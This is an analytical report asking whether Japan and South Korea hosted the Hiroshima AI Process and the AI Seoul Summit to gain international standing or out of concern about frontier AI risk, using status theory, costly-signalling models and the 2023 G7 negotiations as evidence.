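# Did Japan and South Korea host AI summits for standing or out of concern about frontier risk?

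## The summits Japan and Korea hosted, and the claim about their motives

Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of advanced economies, to launch the Hiroshima AI Process. These negotiations produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with Britain in May 2024, the second in a series that Britain had started six months earlier. Both sets of talks covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

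By 2026 both governments were presenting AI largely as an industry to build and sell. On its page *AI Diplomacy*, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes intensifying competition between nations and lists the global expansion of Japan's AI business among its aims, alongside "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung (2026), went to the home of the American technology industry to present his country's vision to business leaders in his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*. The two governments may once have taken the dangers of frontier AI seriously and later become less concerned. Or they may have put industry first all along and hosted the talks mainly for the standing this gave them among the countries that write AI rules. The second reading is the claim at issue, and it depends on what each government hosted.

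### Japan and the Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 has no treaty or permanent secretariat, and it works by consensus. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* explains that the presidency passes each year in a fixed order: France, the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada. The European Union attends but does not hold the presidency. The country holding the presidency sets the year's priorities, hosts the leaders' summit and organises the ministers' meetings.

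Japan did not bid for the 2023 G7 summit and would have hosted it whatever its government thought about AI. It did choose to put AI on the agenda, but the other members had to agree to every text, so the Hiroshima documents are an imperfect guide to what Japan itself wanted.

The mandate came from the leaders' meeting in Hiroshima. AI takes up part of one paragraph, the thirty-eighth, in their communiqué of 20 May 2023 (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2023). The same paragraph also covers virtual worlds and quantum technology. The leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The ministers would have help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research for mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership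 on AI (GPAI), an international body that runs practical AI projects. The leaders suggested that the discussions cover governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and other foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use.

G7 ministers met online on 7 September 2023 and endorsed an OECD survey of the risks and opportunities of generative AI (G7 ministers' statement, 7 September 2023). The main texts followed on 30 October, when G7 leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI and a code of conduct that turns the principles into more detailed instructions (G7 leaders' statement, 30 October 2023). The leaders called on developers to commit to the code and promised to review both documents as the technology changed. They also looked forward to Britain's AI Safety Summit, then two days away.

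No company has a legal duty to follow the code. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes it as "common guidance" that could gain force indirectly if firms write it into contracts, courts consult it in liability cases or legislators borrow from it.

On 1 December the ministers completed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects such as labelling AI-generated content. There were now twelve principles, which applied to everyone who builds or uses advanced AI. The twelfth is to use AI responsibly and improve digital literacy. The G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 also contains a work plan for Italy's 2024 presidency, under which members would seek support outside the G7 and draft a proposal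 for monitoring whether developers followed the code. The ministers called their framework the "first successful" international one to combine principles with a code of conduct. The leaders endorsed it and repeated the phrase in the G7 leaders' statement of 6 December 2023, where they credited the achievement to the process "under Japan's G7 Presidency".

Japan kept promoting the Hiroshima AI Process after its G7 presidency ended. It chaired the OECD's annual ministerial council in 2024, and at a side event on 2 May, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the spirit of the process. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) listed 49 founding countries and regions: the G7 members, the European Union and 41 others, including South Korea but not China. Most belonged to the OECD, though India, Laos, Thailand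 and the United Arab Emirates also joined. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thanked Kishida by video for leading the effort.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Korea's part began with the AI Safety Summit that Britain convened at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies and other groups attended, according to the UK government. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, treat the meeting as the moment when policymakers turned from "AI ethics" to the safety of the most advanced models. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on cooperation over AI safety. Some countries also agreed with the companies on state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute.

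An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies AI models, tests them for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and writes guidance on making them safer. Institutes in different countries can also share test methods and data, so none has to develop the science alone.

At the opening of the Bletchley summit, Britain announced that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France would host another in a year (The Korea Times, *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits*, 2023). Korea's science ministry described its own event more modestly, as a "mini virtual summit" that Korea would co-host to review progress since Bletchley and prepare the agenda for France (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance*, 2023). The Korean government agreed to host rather than being assigned the meeting by rotation, and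 it joined a series whose founding subject Britain had already chosen.

The event was somewhat larger than planned. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired the leaders' session on 21 May 2024, which did take place online. Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired an in-person meeting of ministers in Seoul on 22 May. Korea ran a separate AI Global Forum alongside the ministers' session, with mostly the same participants.

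Each day produced its own documents. The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They named "innovation" and "inclusivity" as goals alongside safety and promised to keep working on putting the Hiroshima code into practice, so the Korean summit supported the Japanese process. An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, commits the same governments to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Allen and Adamson note that Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own AI safety institutes.

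A wider group, 27 countries and the European Union, signed the ministers' statement of 22 May, which includes language on severe risks from frontier models. Accounts differ on whether China signed it. Tae Yeon Eom reports in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* that Chinese representatives did. The better evidence is the official list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which does not include China, although the same release confirms that Chinese officials attended in person.

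Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the French summit, explaining how they would measure those risks. The signatories listed in Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI* include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, China's Zhipu.ai and two Korean firms, Naver and Samsung Electronics, but no Japanese company. The number of signatories later reached 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

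At the Global Forum, a partly overlapping group of fourteen companies adopted a different text, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) names Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom among them and describes a general promise to develop AI safely and sustainably.

| Date | Document | Who adopted it | Whose conduct it concerns |
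|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct | G7 leaders | Developers of advanced AI |
| 1 December 2023 | Hiroshima Comprehensive Policy Framework | G7 digital ministers, then leaders | Everyone who builds or uses advanced AI |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Mainly the governments themselves |
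| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | The companies that signed |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Governments, with requests to developers |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul AI Business Pledge | 14 companies | The companies that signed |

All six are voluntary. Neither Japan nor Korea took on a legal duty to limit frontier AI by hosting these talks.

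### The thesis in premises

In this report, standing means a state's rank in the eyes of other states. Rule-setting means writing the principles, codes and standards that other states and companies use. Frontier risk is severe harm from frontier AI, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over a system. Conviction is a belief that this risk is serious, held firmly enough that a government would give something up to reduce it. Promotion means policy to build, fund and spread AI at home and to sell it abroad.

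The thesis then runs as follows, for each country separately:

1. The government hosted mainly because it wanted standing in rule-setting.
2. Its conviction about frontier risk was weak, or borrowed from partners who cared more.
3. Promotion already came first in its AI policy when it hosted.

Therefore its later emphasis on promotion is continuity: the government did not abandon an earlier priority, because safety had never been one.

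Kishida pledged to take the lead in writing global rules for generative AI on the day he launched the Friends Group, as KrASIA reported in *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework* (2024). Minister Lee, back from Bletchley, wanted Korea to become "the center of international discussions on AI norms", as quoted by The Asia Business Daily in *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*. These statements suggest that both governments wanted credit, as every host does. But the first premise is that they hosted mainly for credit, and the statements do not show that it outweighed their other reasons.

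For the second premise, a supporter could cite Kishida (2024), *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, in which the only danger he named was disinformation. For Korea, the supporter would stress that the subject of frontier risk reached Seoul from a British summit. An early Korean source for the third premise is the science ministry's release on Bletchley, which reports that the delegation argued for minimal regulation in meetings with other governments there, so as not to hold back industry. The delegation also asked those governments to back Busan's bid for the 2030 World Expo. For Japan, the third premise depends more on budgets and ministers' instructions around 2023 than on summit statements.

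Several authors make claims close to parts of this argument. Eom writes that the Seoul summit bolstered Korea's role in global AI leadership, which is a claim about the effect of hosting, not its motive. Allen and Adamson see "some merit" in the complaint that adding topics other than safety diluted the series, but they also credit Seoul with a real gain in the spread of safety institutes. *Shaping Global AI Governance* suggests an alternative to the first premise, presenting the Hiroshima code as a useful way to make national rules compatible and spare companies from complying twice. None of these authors combines the three premises to draw the conclusion, so the thesis is best treated as a hypothesis.

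The argument also has a gap, even if all three premises are true. A government that cared little about frontier risk might still found and fund a safety institute, because a host without one would look foolish. If it later cut the institute's funding, its conduct would have changed without any change in its beliefs. That would count as a retreat, meaning a fall in what the government says, spends or requires on frontier risk compared with its own earlier level. The conclusion therefore needs evidence of what each government did after its summit, as well as why it hosted.

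## Standing, influence and conviction: what each motive predicts

A government may host an AI summit to gain standing or because it fears frontier AI. Either way, it will talk about safety in public, so hosting and speeches reveal little about Japan's or South Korea's motives. Telling the motives apart requires working out what else each would lead a government to do. Political scientists have studied how states seek standing and, mostly in separate work, how observers can tell sincere promises from empty ones.

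### Standing and the motives near it

Academics call standing "status". Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, in *Status in World Politics*, define it as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes", such as wealth, military strength, culture and diplomatic weight. Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues (2017), in *Moral authority and status in International Relations*, quote political scientist Jonathan Renshon's shorter definition, a state's "standing, or rank, in a status community". That community is the group of states whose opinion counts, such as the state's neighbours, its usual competitors or the great powers.

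On either definition, a state cannot give itself standing. A Japanese minister may believe that Japan leads the world on AI rules, but Japan has standing only if other governments share that belief and treat Japan accordingly. According to Paul and colleagues, France and Taiwan held great-power seats on the United Nations Security Council after the Second World War because the existing great powers treated them as great powers, not because of their material strength. Standing is also relative, since a rank has no value if every state holds it. It can mean membership of a club or a position inside one. Paul and colleagues list summit meetings, elite clubs and leading posts in international organisations among its visible markers. So a summit may give its host some standing whatever the host's reason for holding it.

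Scholars disagree about how solid the concept of status is. *Taking interaction seriously* calls the field's definitions "vague, incomplete, and incompatible", while *The Status of Status in World Politics* holds that the building blocks are well understood. In practice, status is easy to assert as a motive but hard to demonstrate. Wohlforth and colleagues quote Renshon's complaint that scholars' understanding of status lags far behind their confidence that it matters. Most of the research also concerns great powers and war, which are very different from AI summits.

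Four other motives are easy to confuse with the wish for standing. The first is influence, which means getting other states or companies to act differently. Norway spent decades building a reputation as a peacemaker, yet Wohlforth and colleagues found it "often hard to pin down" what influence the country gained. Japan could likewise win credit for the Hiroshima code even if no company changed anything because of it. Conversely, an official who quietly rewrites a technical standard may have a lot of influence without bringing the country any standing.

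Commercial gain means hosting to win exports, investment or rules that match those of foreign markets. Loyalty to an ally means hosting because Washington or London wanted it. Conviction means hosting out of concern about frontier risk.

The thesis can therefore be wrong even about a government that had no conviction about frontier risk. If Japan mainly wanted compatible rules for its companies, the thesis's first premise is false for Japan, even if nobody in the government worried about loss of control.

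### Gaining standing by doing good and by joining clubs

Small and middle-sized states cannot match the great powers' military or economic strength. Wohlforth and colleagues argue that some of them compete instead to be recognised as "good" states. They can do this by following an ethical tradition such as humanism, helping to maintain international order, or supporting the leading power. Norway did all three when it sent a field hospital to the Korean War, a humanitarian contribution that supported American leadership and that the Americans found useful.

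The process runs roughly as follows. A state takes on a problem that the great powers care about and contributes more than others expect from a country of its size. A great power notices and says so in public, and other governments then revise their view of the country. Barack Obama did Norway this service in 2011 by saying that it "punches above its weight". (Obama said the same of Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and the Philippines, which rather reduced the value of the compliment.)

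States can seek status cheaply. Norway's foreign ministry ran its peace and mediation unit with about ten employees and $75 million a year, which most comparable states could afford. The authors think Norway stood out because it was willing to pay for visible projects that were sure to win American recognition. They also hypothesize that states attach their own brand to a policy or concept largely in the hope of higher status. A process named after Hiroshima would fit this hypothesis, but so would many other diplomatic texts named after the place of a meeting.

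Tristen Naylor, a scholar of the G7 and G20, says in E-International Relations' *Interview* that a state's status depends on what it has, how it behaves and "who you hang out with". In LSE's *Joining the club*, Naylor gives the example of Mexico, which was not an obvious top-ranking power but got into the G20 by presenting itself as a good global citizen. Members keep competing for position once they are inside, and they also protect the club's exclusivity. Naylor (2022), in *Social closure and the reproduction of stratified international order*, describes a pattern in which those at the top exclude others and those below imitate those at the top.

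On Naylor's account, Japan and Korea had different things to gain. Japan already sits in the G7, so it could hope to rise within the group or keep the group important. According to E-International Relations' *Social Closure and International Society*, a review of Naylor's book, Japan and Germany previously objected to expanding this kind of summit into the G20, partly because they feared losing their privileged position. Korea is outside the G7, but at Seoul its president co-chaired a leaders' session that included all seven G7 members. If standing was the aim, Korea had more to gain from a single meeting than Japan did.

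In *The G7 Hiroshima Summit Offers a New Era of Japanese Internationalism*, Naylor (2023) saw the summit as a chance for Japan to turn from a major economic player into "a critical global power". The article, written during the summit, is about Ukraine, India and Japan's defence posture and does not mention AI. Japan may have wanted its G7 presidency as a whole to raise its standing without choosing AI as the way to do it.

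### Middle powers, and whether Japan is one

Writers on Korean and Japanese diplomacy often use the term "middle power". Cold War scholars mostly defined middle powers by size, population or location. Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Nossal proposed defining them by behaviour. A policy brief from CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, summarises their definition: middle powers work through institutions and coalitions, seek consensus, and look for outcomes that benefit everyone. Cooper calls the method "niche diplomacy". A state with limited means concentrates on a few problems where it can make a difference, as the Netherlands has done with international law and Switzerland with mediation. AI safety could be such a niche.

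The definition has drawn several objections. CSDS itself warns that middle powers were never such good citizens as the model suggests. Robertson and Carr argue that the concept is inseparable from its built-in assumptions, including good conduct, and is becoming less applicable to the real world. *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model* objects that the usual definition covers diplomatic preferences but neglects influence. It proposes reserving the term for states that can also secure the outcomes they want, and tests this alternative on Brazil and South Africa.

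If hosting cooperative summits is part of what makes Korea a middle power, then being a middle power cannot explain why Korea hosted one. Calling Korea a middle power also does not establish its motive, because a government convinced of frontier risk but with modest resources would also pick a niche and build a coalition.

South Korea fits the term "middle power" fairly well. Semafor's *South Africa, the G20, and the new US presidency* lists it with Indonesia among the G20's middle powers. Japan is harder to classify. Yoshihide Soeya, a political scientist at Keio University, argued in a talk described in the Tokyo Foundation's *Japan's Middle-Power Diplomacy* (2009) that Japan should adopt an independent grand strategy as a middle power. He has also disputed the common Korean view that four great powers, including Japan, surround the peninsula. According to an account by the Rising Powers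 Initiative, he classes both Japan and South Korea as middle powers.

That is advice about what Japan ought to be, and Tokyo has not fully followed it. Tana and Belaro (2023), in *Re-Evaluating Japan's Middle Power Diplomacy*, find that constraints keep Japan from fully adopting the middle-power role, chiefly its lack of coercive military force and strong antimilitarism at home. Pride may be another obstacle. HCSS's *A Balancing Act*, a Dutch study of the Netherlands' position, notes that people can take the "middle power" label to mean accepting second-rank status. For the test of motives, the dispute mainly affects what would count as a gain for Japan. A state that already thinks of itself as a leading power hosts to keep its rank, and its officials may boast less than those of a state trying to raise its rank.

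### Telling a convinced government from an ambitious one

The standard tool for judging sincerity is the costly signal, an act that a sincere actor would be willing to take and an insincere one would not. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs by spending money up front, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will hurt them later if they break it, usually because voters punish them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he notes that the logic fails in some real cases and calls this a puzzle.

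Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extended the scheme by separating the timing of a cost from its dependence on later conduct:

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost, which it can recover by keeping its word |
| It pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands, where it pays only if it breaks its word |

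CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four types to AI. A public commitment to test models is an example of tying hands. Licensing rules and test facilities are sunk costs, sustained verification of AI systems is an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost. Most acts combine several types. When a government founds an AI safety institute, the equipment is a sunk cost and the salaries are instalments. The government can stop paying instalments in a later budget, so an institute that is still funded in its third year is better evidence than one that has just opened.

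The size of a signal's cost also affects its credibility. In Quek's experiments, three of the signals were more credible than free ones only when their cost was high. The exception was reducible costs, which raised credibility even when they were small. However, the experiments measured what people believed, not whether the sender was sincere.

Fearon was writing about leaders who want to convince other states of their resolve. Japan and Korea were not threatening anyone, and a government that wants standing may be willing to spend money to get it. Paul and colleagues suggest that China may be building aircraft carriers because they are so expensive. They also observe that India competes to put a person on the moon while often failing to provide toilets in urban slums. Status-seekers spend money on things others can see, so high cost alone is not enough to show conviction about AI.

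A little algebra makes the condition exact. Let *c* be the cost of some act to the government, *s* the value it expects from the resulting standing, and *r* the value it places on the resulting fall in frontier risk. A government that cares only about standing will act when *s* is greater than *c*. A convinced government, which may enjoy standing as well, will act when *s* + *r* is greater than *c*. The act separates the two only when

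*s* < *c* < *s* + *r*.

A summit fails this condition because *s* is large, so both governments host. A well-publicized safety institute may fail it for the same reason. A testing team whose work goes unnoticed outside the field could pass. So could a legal duty that annoys the country's largest technology firms and earns no praise abroad.

The condition also shows why the absence of a costly act is weaker evidence than its presence. A government convinced of the risk will still decline to act if it thinks the act would barely reduce that risk (a small *r*), perhaps because the most dangerous models come from American and Chinese companies it cannot control. Equally, a strict rule costs little if no domestic firm builds a model it covers.

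*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which discusses how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, raises two further problems. Voters may not care if a leader breaks a promise made to foreigners, in which case the promise does not constrain the leader. The second problem is "type shift", in which officials leave or change their minds, so a signal that was honest when one government sent it is weak evidence about the next. Korea has moved from President Yoon to President Lee since the Seoul summit, so evidence from Lee's term does not by itself show why Korea decided to host.

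### The predictions

Applied to an AI summit, the five motives lead to different expectations.

| Evidence | Standing | Influence | Commercial gain | Loyalty to an ally | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements abroad | Leadership, "firsts", the country's role as a bridge | Precise proposals and requests to adopt them | Compatible rules, investment, market access | The ally's themes in the ally's words | Specific severe harms, even before an audience that prefers other topics |
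| Statements at home | National rank | Which ideas other states took up | Jobs, exports and domestic firms | The value of the alliance | The same warnings as abroad |
| Budgets | Conferences and institutions that foreigners notice | Negotiators, standards experts, secretariats | Chips, data centres, subsidies | Whatever the ally asks for | Steady money for testing and research, including work nobody sees |
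| Choice of ministers | A leader or foreign minister who fronts the event | Specialists who stay in post | Industry or economy ministers | Foreign or security ministers | A minister with orders to reduce risk and the power to overrule promoters |
| Binding rules | Few, unless being first brings prestige | Rules that others can copy | Light rules that match those of export markets | Rules close to the ally's | Enforceable duties on frontier developers, despite industry's objections |
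| Conduct once the audience loses interest | A move to the next prestigious subject | Continued work in technical bodies | Continued promotion | A change of line when the ally changes | Spending and duties hold |

Some rows are better tests of motive than others. Almost every host speaks of leadership abroad, and most governments hope AI will bring jobs, whatever they think of its dangers, so neither is strong evidence. A large promotion budget is compatible with conviction as long as it doesn't reduce funding for safety. Ministers' titles are also weak evidence, because prime ministers hand out posts to satisfy parties and factions. A minister's written instructions are better evidence.

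The difference between the first two rows may be more informative than either row alone. If a government warns of catastrophe at an international summit but speaks to its own voters only about growth, it is probably telling the foreign audience what that audience wants to hear, out of ambition or loyalty to an ally.

The last row could be the best test, but it needs careful interpretation. Standing depends on what powerful states admire, so a status-seeking government should lose interest in frontier risk once those states do. A loyal ally would behave much the same. Their behaviour would differ if the leading power dropped the subject while other respected states kept it, because a status-seeker can then seek approval from those states. A government convinced of the risk might still cut a safety programme in a fiscal crisis, but it would cut other programmes too, so the relevant figure is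 safety's share of the cuts.

A government may also pass binding rules for standing, since being first in the world with an AI law brings prestige. To count as strong evidence of conviction, a law should include duties that cover the most capable models and that a government seeking only to be first would have left out.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. The new odds of one explanation against another equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true divided by its probability if the second is true. The numbers that follow are invented and are not estimates for Japan or Korea.

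Suppose an observer thinks, before looking at any evidence, that a country is equally likely to have hosted a summit mainly for standing or mainly from conviction. The odds are then 1 to 1.

| Evidence | Probability if mainly standing | Probability if mainly conviction |
|---|---|---|
| A minister boasts that the summit raised the country's rank | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| The government imposes a safety duty that industry and voters dislike | 0.05 | 0.30 |

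First, the minister boasts that the country matters. The probability of this boast is 0.90 if the motive was standing and 0.75 if it was concern about frontier risk, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. The odds move from even to 1.2 to 1 in favour of standing, which raises its probability from 50% to about 55%. The rise is small because politicians who fear AI also like to tell voters that their country matters.

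Next the government imposes the unpopular duty. The ratio is now 0.05 / 0.30, or one sixth, so the odds fall from 1.2 to 0.2, and the probability that the motive was standing drops from 55% to about 17%. The duty is unlikely under both explanations, since most governments avoid unpopular rules, but it is only one sixth as likely under standing as under the other explanation.

If instead the government imposes no such duty, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36. This raises the odds from 1.2 to about 1.63 and the probability that standing was the motive to 62%. The absence of a duty therefore supports the thesis, but far less strongly than a duty would count against it.

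Two variations show where the method can go wrong. Treating five boasts as independent would raise the odds of standing to about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%. But ministers repeat lines that the same office wrote for them, so five speeches may be barely stronger evidence than one. The result also changes if the duty brings prestige, perhaps because no other country has one. A status-seeker might then adopt it with a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.05. The probability of standing after one boast and the duty would be 44%, not 17%, because most of the duty's weight as evidence depended on the assumption that it would bring no prestige.

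The example also leaves out commercial gain, influence and loyalty as motives. Evidence against conviction can support any of these, so an observer who considers only conviction and standing will overstate the case for standing.

### Mixed motives and divided governments

One could object that trying to separate these motives is naive because real motives mix, as Norway's ministers admitted. Knut Vollebæk, a former foreign minister whom Wohlforth and colleagues quote at length, cited conviction, loyalty, standing and commerce in one answer. He said that Norway's work abroad expressed moral values and also served hard-headed national interests. Norway became involved in Haiti, he said, because Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, asked for help. Agreeing made the minister interesting to Albright, and after a while he could bring up salmon.

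Motives can also change while a policy stays the same. Jan Petersen criticised Norway's peace diplomacy before he became foreign minister in 2001. He came to support it after finding that the British and American foreign ministers wanted to talk about Sri Lanka, where Norway was mediating. "Peace processes make us interesting", he said in 2002. Wohlforth and colleagues accept that the policy may not have begun as a way of seeking status. Similarly, a boast made after a successful summit may not show why the government chose to host, since the speaker may have noticed the prestige only at the summit.

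The other half of the objection is that different parts of a government can have different motives. A foreign ministry may want a summit for the country's standing, while a science ministry wants help with testing models and an industry ministry hopes to attract investors. Asking what "Korea" wanted can hide these differences, which is a good reason to name the official or ministry behind each statement and to give more weight to those who could have stopped the event.

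I don't think the objection defeats the thesis, though.

Budgets and laws result from bargaining between ministries, so they show which concerns prevailed even when no single person held them all. Mixed motives are a problem only for the claim that a government acted "mainly" for one reason, so "mainly" needs to be defined in a way that lets evidence contradict that claim.

Standing can be called the main motive for a particular decision, such as Japan's choice to put AI on the G7 agenda or Korea's agreement to host, if the people who could have blocked it would have gone ahead for a gain in rank alone, and would not have gone ahead without that gain. This can't be tested directly, so the nearest substitute is to find choices where standing and safety favored different options, such as a prestigious event and an obscure testing budget, and see which the government preferred. Choices made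 close to the date of the decision are stronger evidence than later ones, for the reason Petersen's conversion illustrates.

This standard is fairly hard to meet. Suppose a country's foreign ministry wanted standing, its science ministry feared frontier models, and either motive alone would have been enough for the country to host the summit. By this standard, the country did not host mainly for standing, so the first premise is false in its case.

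## Why Japan put AI on the G7 agenda in 2023

Generative AI was a late addition to Japan's G7 agenda. On 23 January 2023, Kishida told parliament that Japan was committed to "leading the world throughout the year" ("The World and Japan" Database). *Japan and the Challenge of G7 Leadership* (2023), an account of the government's aims written shortly before the summit, covers the war in Ukraine, the rule of law and relations with developing countries, but does not mention AI.

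That changed in about five weeks. On 10 April Kishida met Sam Altman, whose company had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. On 19 April he told regional newspaper executives that the leaders would discuss ChatGPT at Hiroshima and that "International rules need to be created", according to BusinessWorld's *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023). By 15 May he hoped to launch what was already called the Hiroshima AI Process, as Arab News Japan's *G7 Hiroshima Summit historically significant* (2023) reported, though the leaders had not yet met to agree on what it would do.

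Japan's speed alone is weak evidence of its motive. A government seeking status would be drawn to a new subject that no other government had claimed, but ChatGPT's sudden popularity would also have hurried a government that was worried about it or wanted a share of the market. The positions Japan took when its partners disagreed are better evidence, and the first disagreement came at the end of April.

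### The argument at Takasaki

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. The agenda published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has six items, with cross-border data flows first and "Responsible AI and Global AI Governance" fifth. The Japan Times (2023) described data flows as one of Japan's key goals for the meeting. Japan had been promoting a policy called Data Free Flow with Trust since it hosted the G20 in 2019. Under this policy, data should cross borders freely while governments protect privacy, security and intellectual property.

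Japan's digital minister, Taro Kono, spent most of his remarks in *April 30th Press Conference* on this policy. Near the end he raised generative AI, mainly as another reason to want the data framework. He said that AI fed with false information could spread fake news, and that mishandled data could expose people's private lives. At the Hiroshima summit, Kishida likewise told the other leaders that trustworthy AI required progress on data flows, and he offered Japanese money towards the new data framework, according to a summary from the Cabinet Office of Japan (2023).

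The ministers argued about AI mainly while drafting their declaration. The Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, obtained drafts from mid-April in which the G7 would aim for consistent AI rules (Asia News Network, 2023). Negotiators also considered a call to assess AI models under common standards. European officials strongly resisted consistent rules, apparently fearing that Japan and the United States, both wary of regulation, would use a common approach to hold back Europe's stricter rules. Negotiators dropped the call for common standards from the final text. The European Union also wanted to treat talks between governments on AI rules as a long-term goal, but Japan got the word "interoperability" into the declaration.

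Interoperability here means that national rules can differ but are compatible enough that a company which meets one country's requirements has done much of the work needed to meet another's. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) accepts that members' policies may vary and stresses that their frameworks should be interoperable.

The Yomiuri's report is some of the best evidence about Japan's motives, because it describes Japanese negotiators who wanted something specific and had to push for it. A host that cared only about credit could have accepted whatever wording the Europeans offered and announced a consensus. Japan's position fits a desire for influence and commercial gain better than a desire for standing. However, the Yomiuri relied on unnamed sources, and Japanese officials had an obvious interest in telling a Japanese newspaper that they had won the point.

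The declaration also proposed topics for future G7 talks on generative AI, including copyright and disinformation but not weapons or loss of control. The leaders adopted the list almost unchanged three weeks later.

The organisers at Takasaki also put on exhibits to promote Japanese information technology to the visiting countries and help it expand abroad, according to *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023), a set of slides on the meeting from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

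### The reasons officials gave

Kishida announced a new advisory body, the AI Strategy Council, on 9 May. Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023) linked the decision to worries about privacy, copyright and false information. The council's eight members included academics, a lawyer and the heads of Sony Research and Sakura Internet, a data-centre company. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. The council first met on 11 May, for forty minutes, and produced a paper on 26 May, just after the summit.

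The AI Strategy Council's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), or "tentative summary of AI issues", is the fullest statement of official thinking from that spring, although the council's members wrote it as outside experts. They open the section on basic ideas with Japan taking a leading role in international rule-making. They argue that AI crosses borders, so one country cannot manage the risks alone. They then suggest fields in which Japan could lead the world, such as AI for disaster relief and manufacturing.

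They list seven risks:

1. leaks of confidential or personal information
2. easier and more sophisticated crime
3. disinformation that destabilises society
4. more sophisticated cyberattacks
5. misuse in schools
6. copyright infringement
7. unemployment

Part of this overlaps with frontier risk. Under crime, the members warn that people could get instructions for making weapons or illegal drugs from generative AI, and they recommend research into controlling it so that it does not give such answers. But they do not list the risk that people could lose control of an AI system. They knew that others were worried about powerful AI in general, since an annex describes the March 2023 open letter in which researchers called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

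The paper also treats failing to use AI as a risk. Japan's deficit in digital services, which the members put at about 4 trillion yen, might grow further if the country has no competitive AI companies of its own. The members justify safety measures partly as "guardrails" that would encourage companies to develop and use AI.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had published an AI white paper in April with similar priorities. Most of its proposals concerned building AI in Japan, opening up data and using AI in government, but the party also asked the government to consider legal limits where AI might cause grave violations of human rights, threaten national security or interfere in democratic processes.

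Seiji Kihara, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, who had sat in on Kishida's meeting with Altman, made the case to voters in simpler terms. In *せいじ便り 94号*, a newsletter published by his supporters' association, Kihara (2023) pointed out that Kishida had met Altman before the other G7 leaders did, and predicted that Japan would lead discussions on AI rules. He named crime, copyright infringement and military use as risks, but he also wrote that nobody can stop technological innovation, so he was not calling for a pause.

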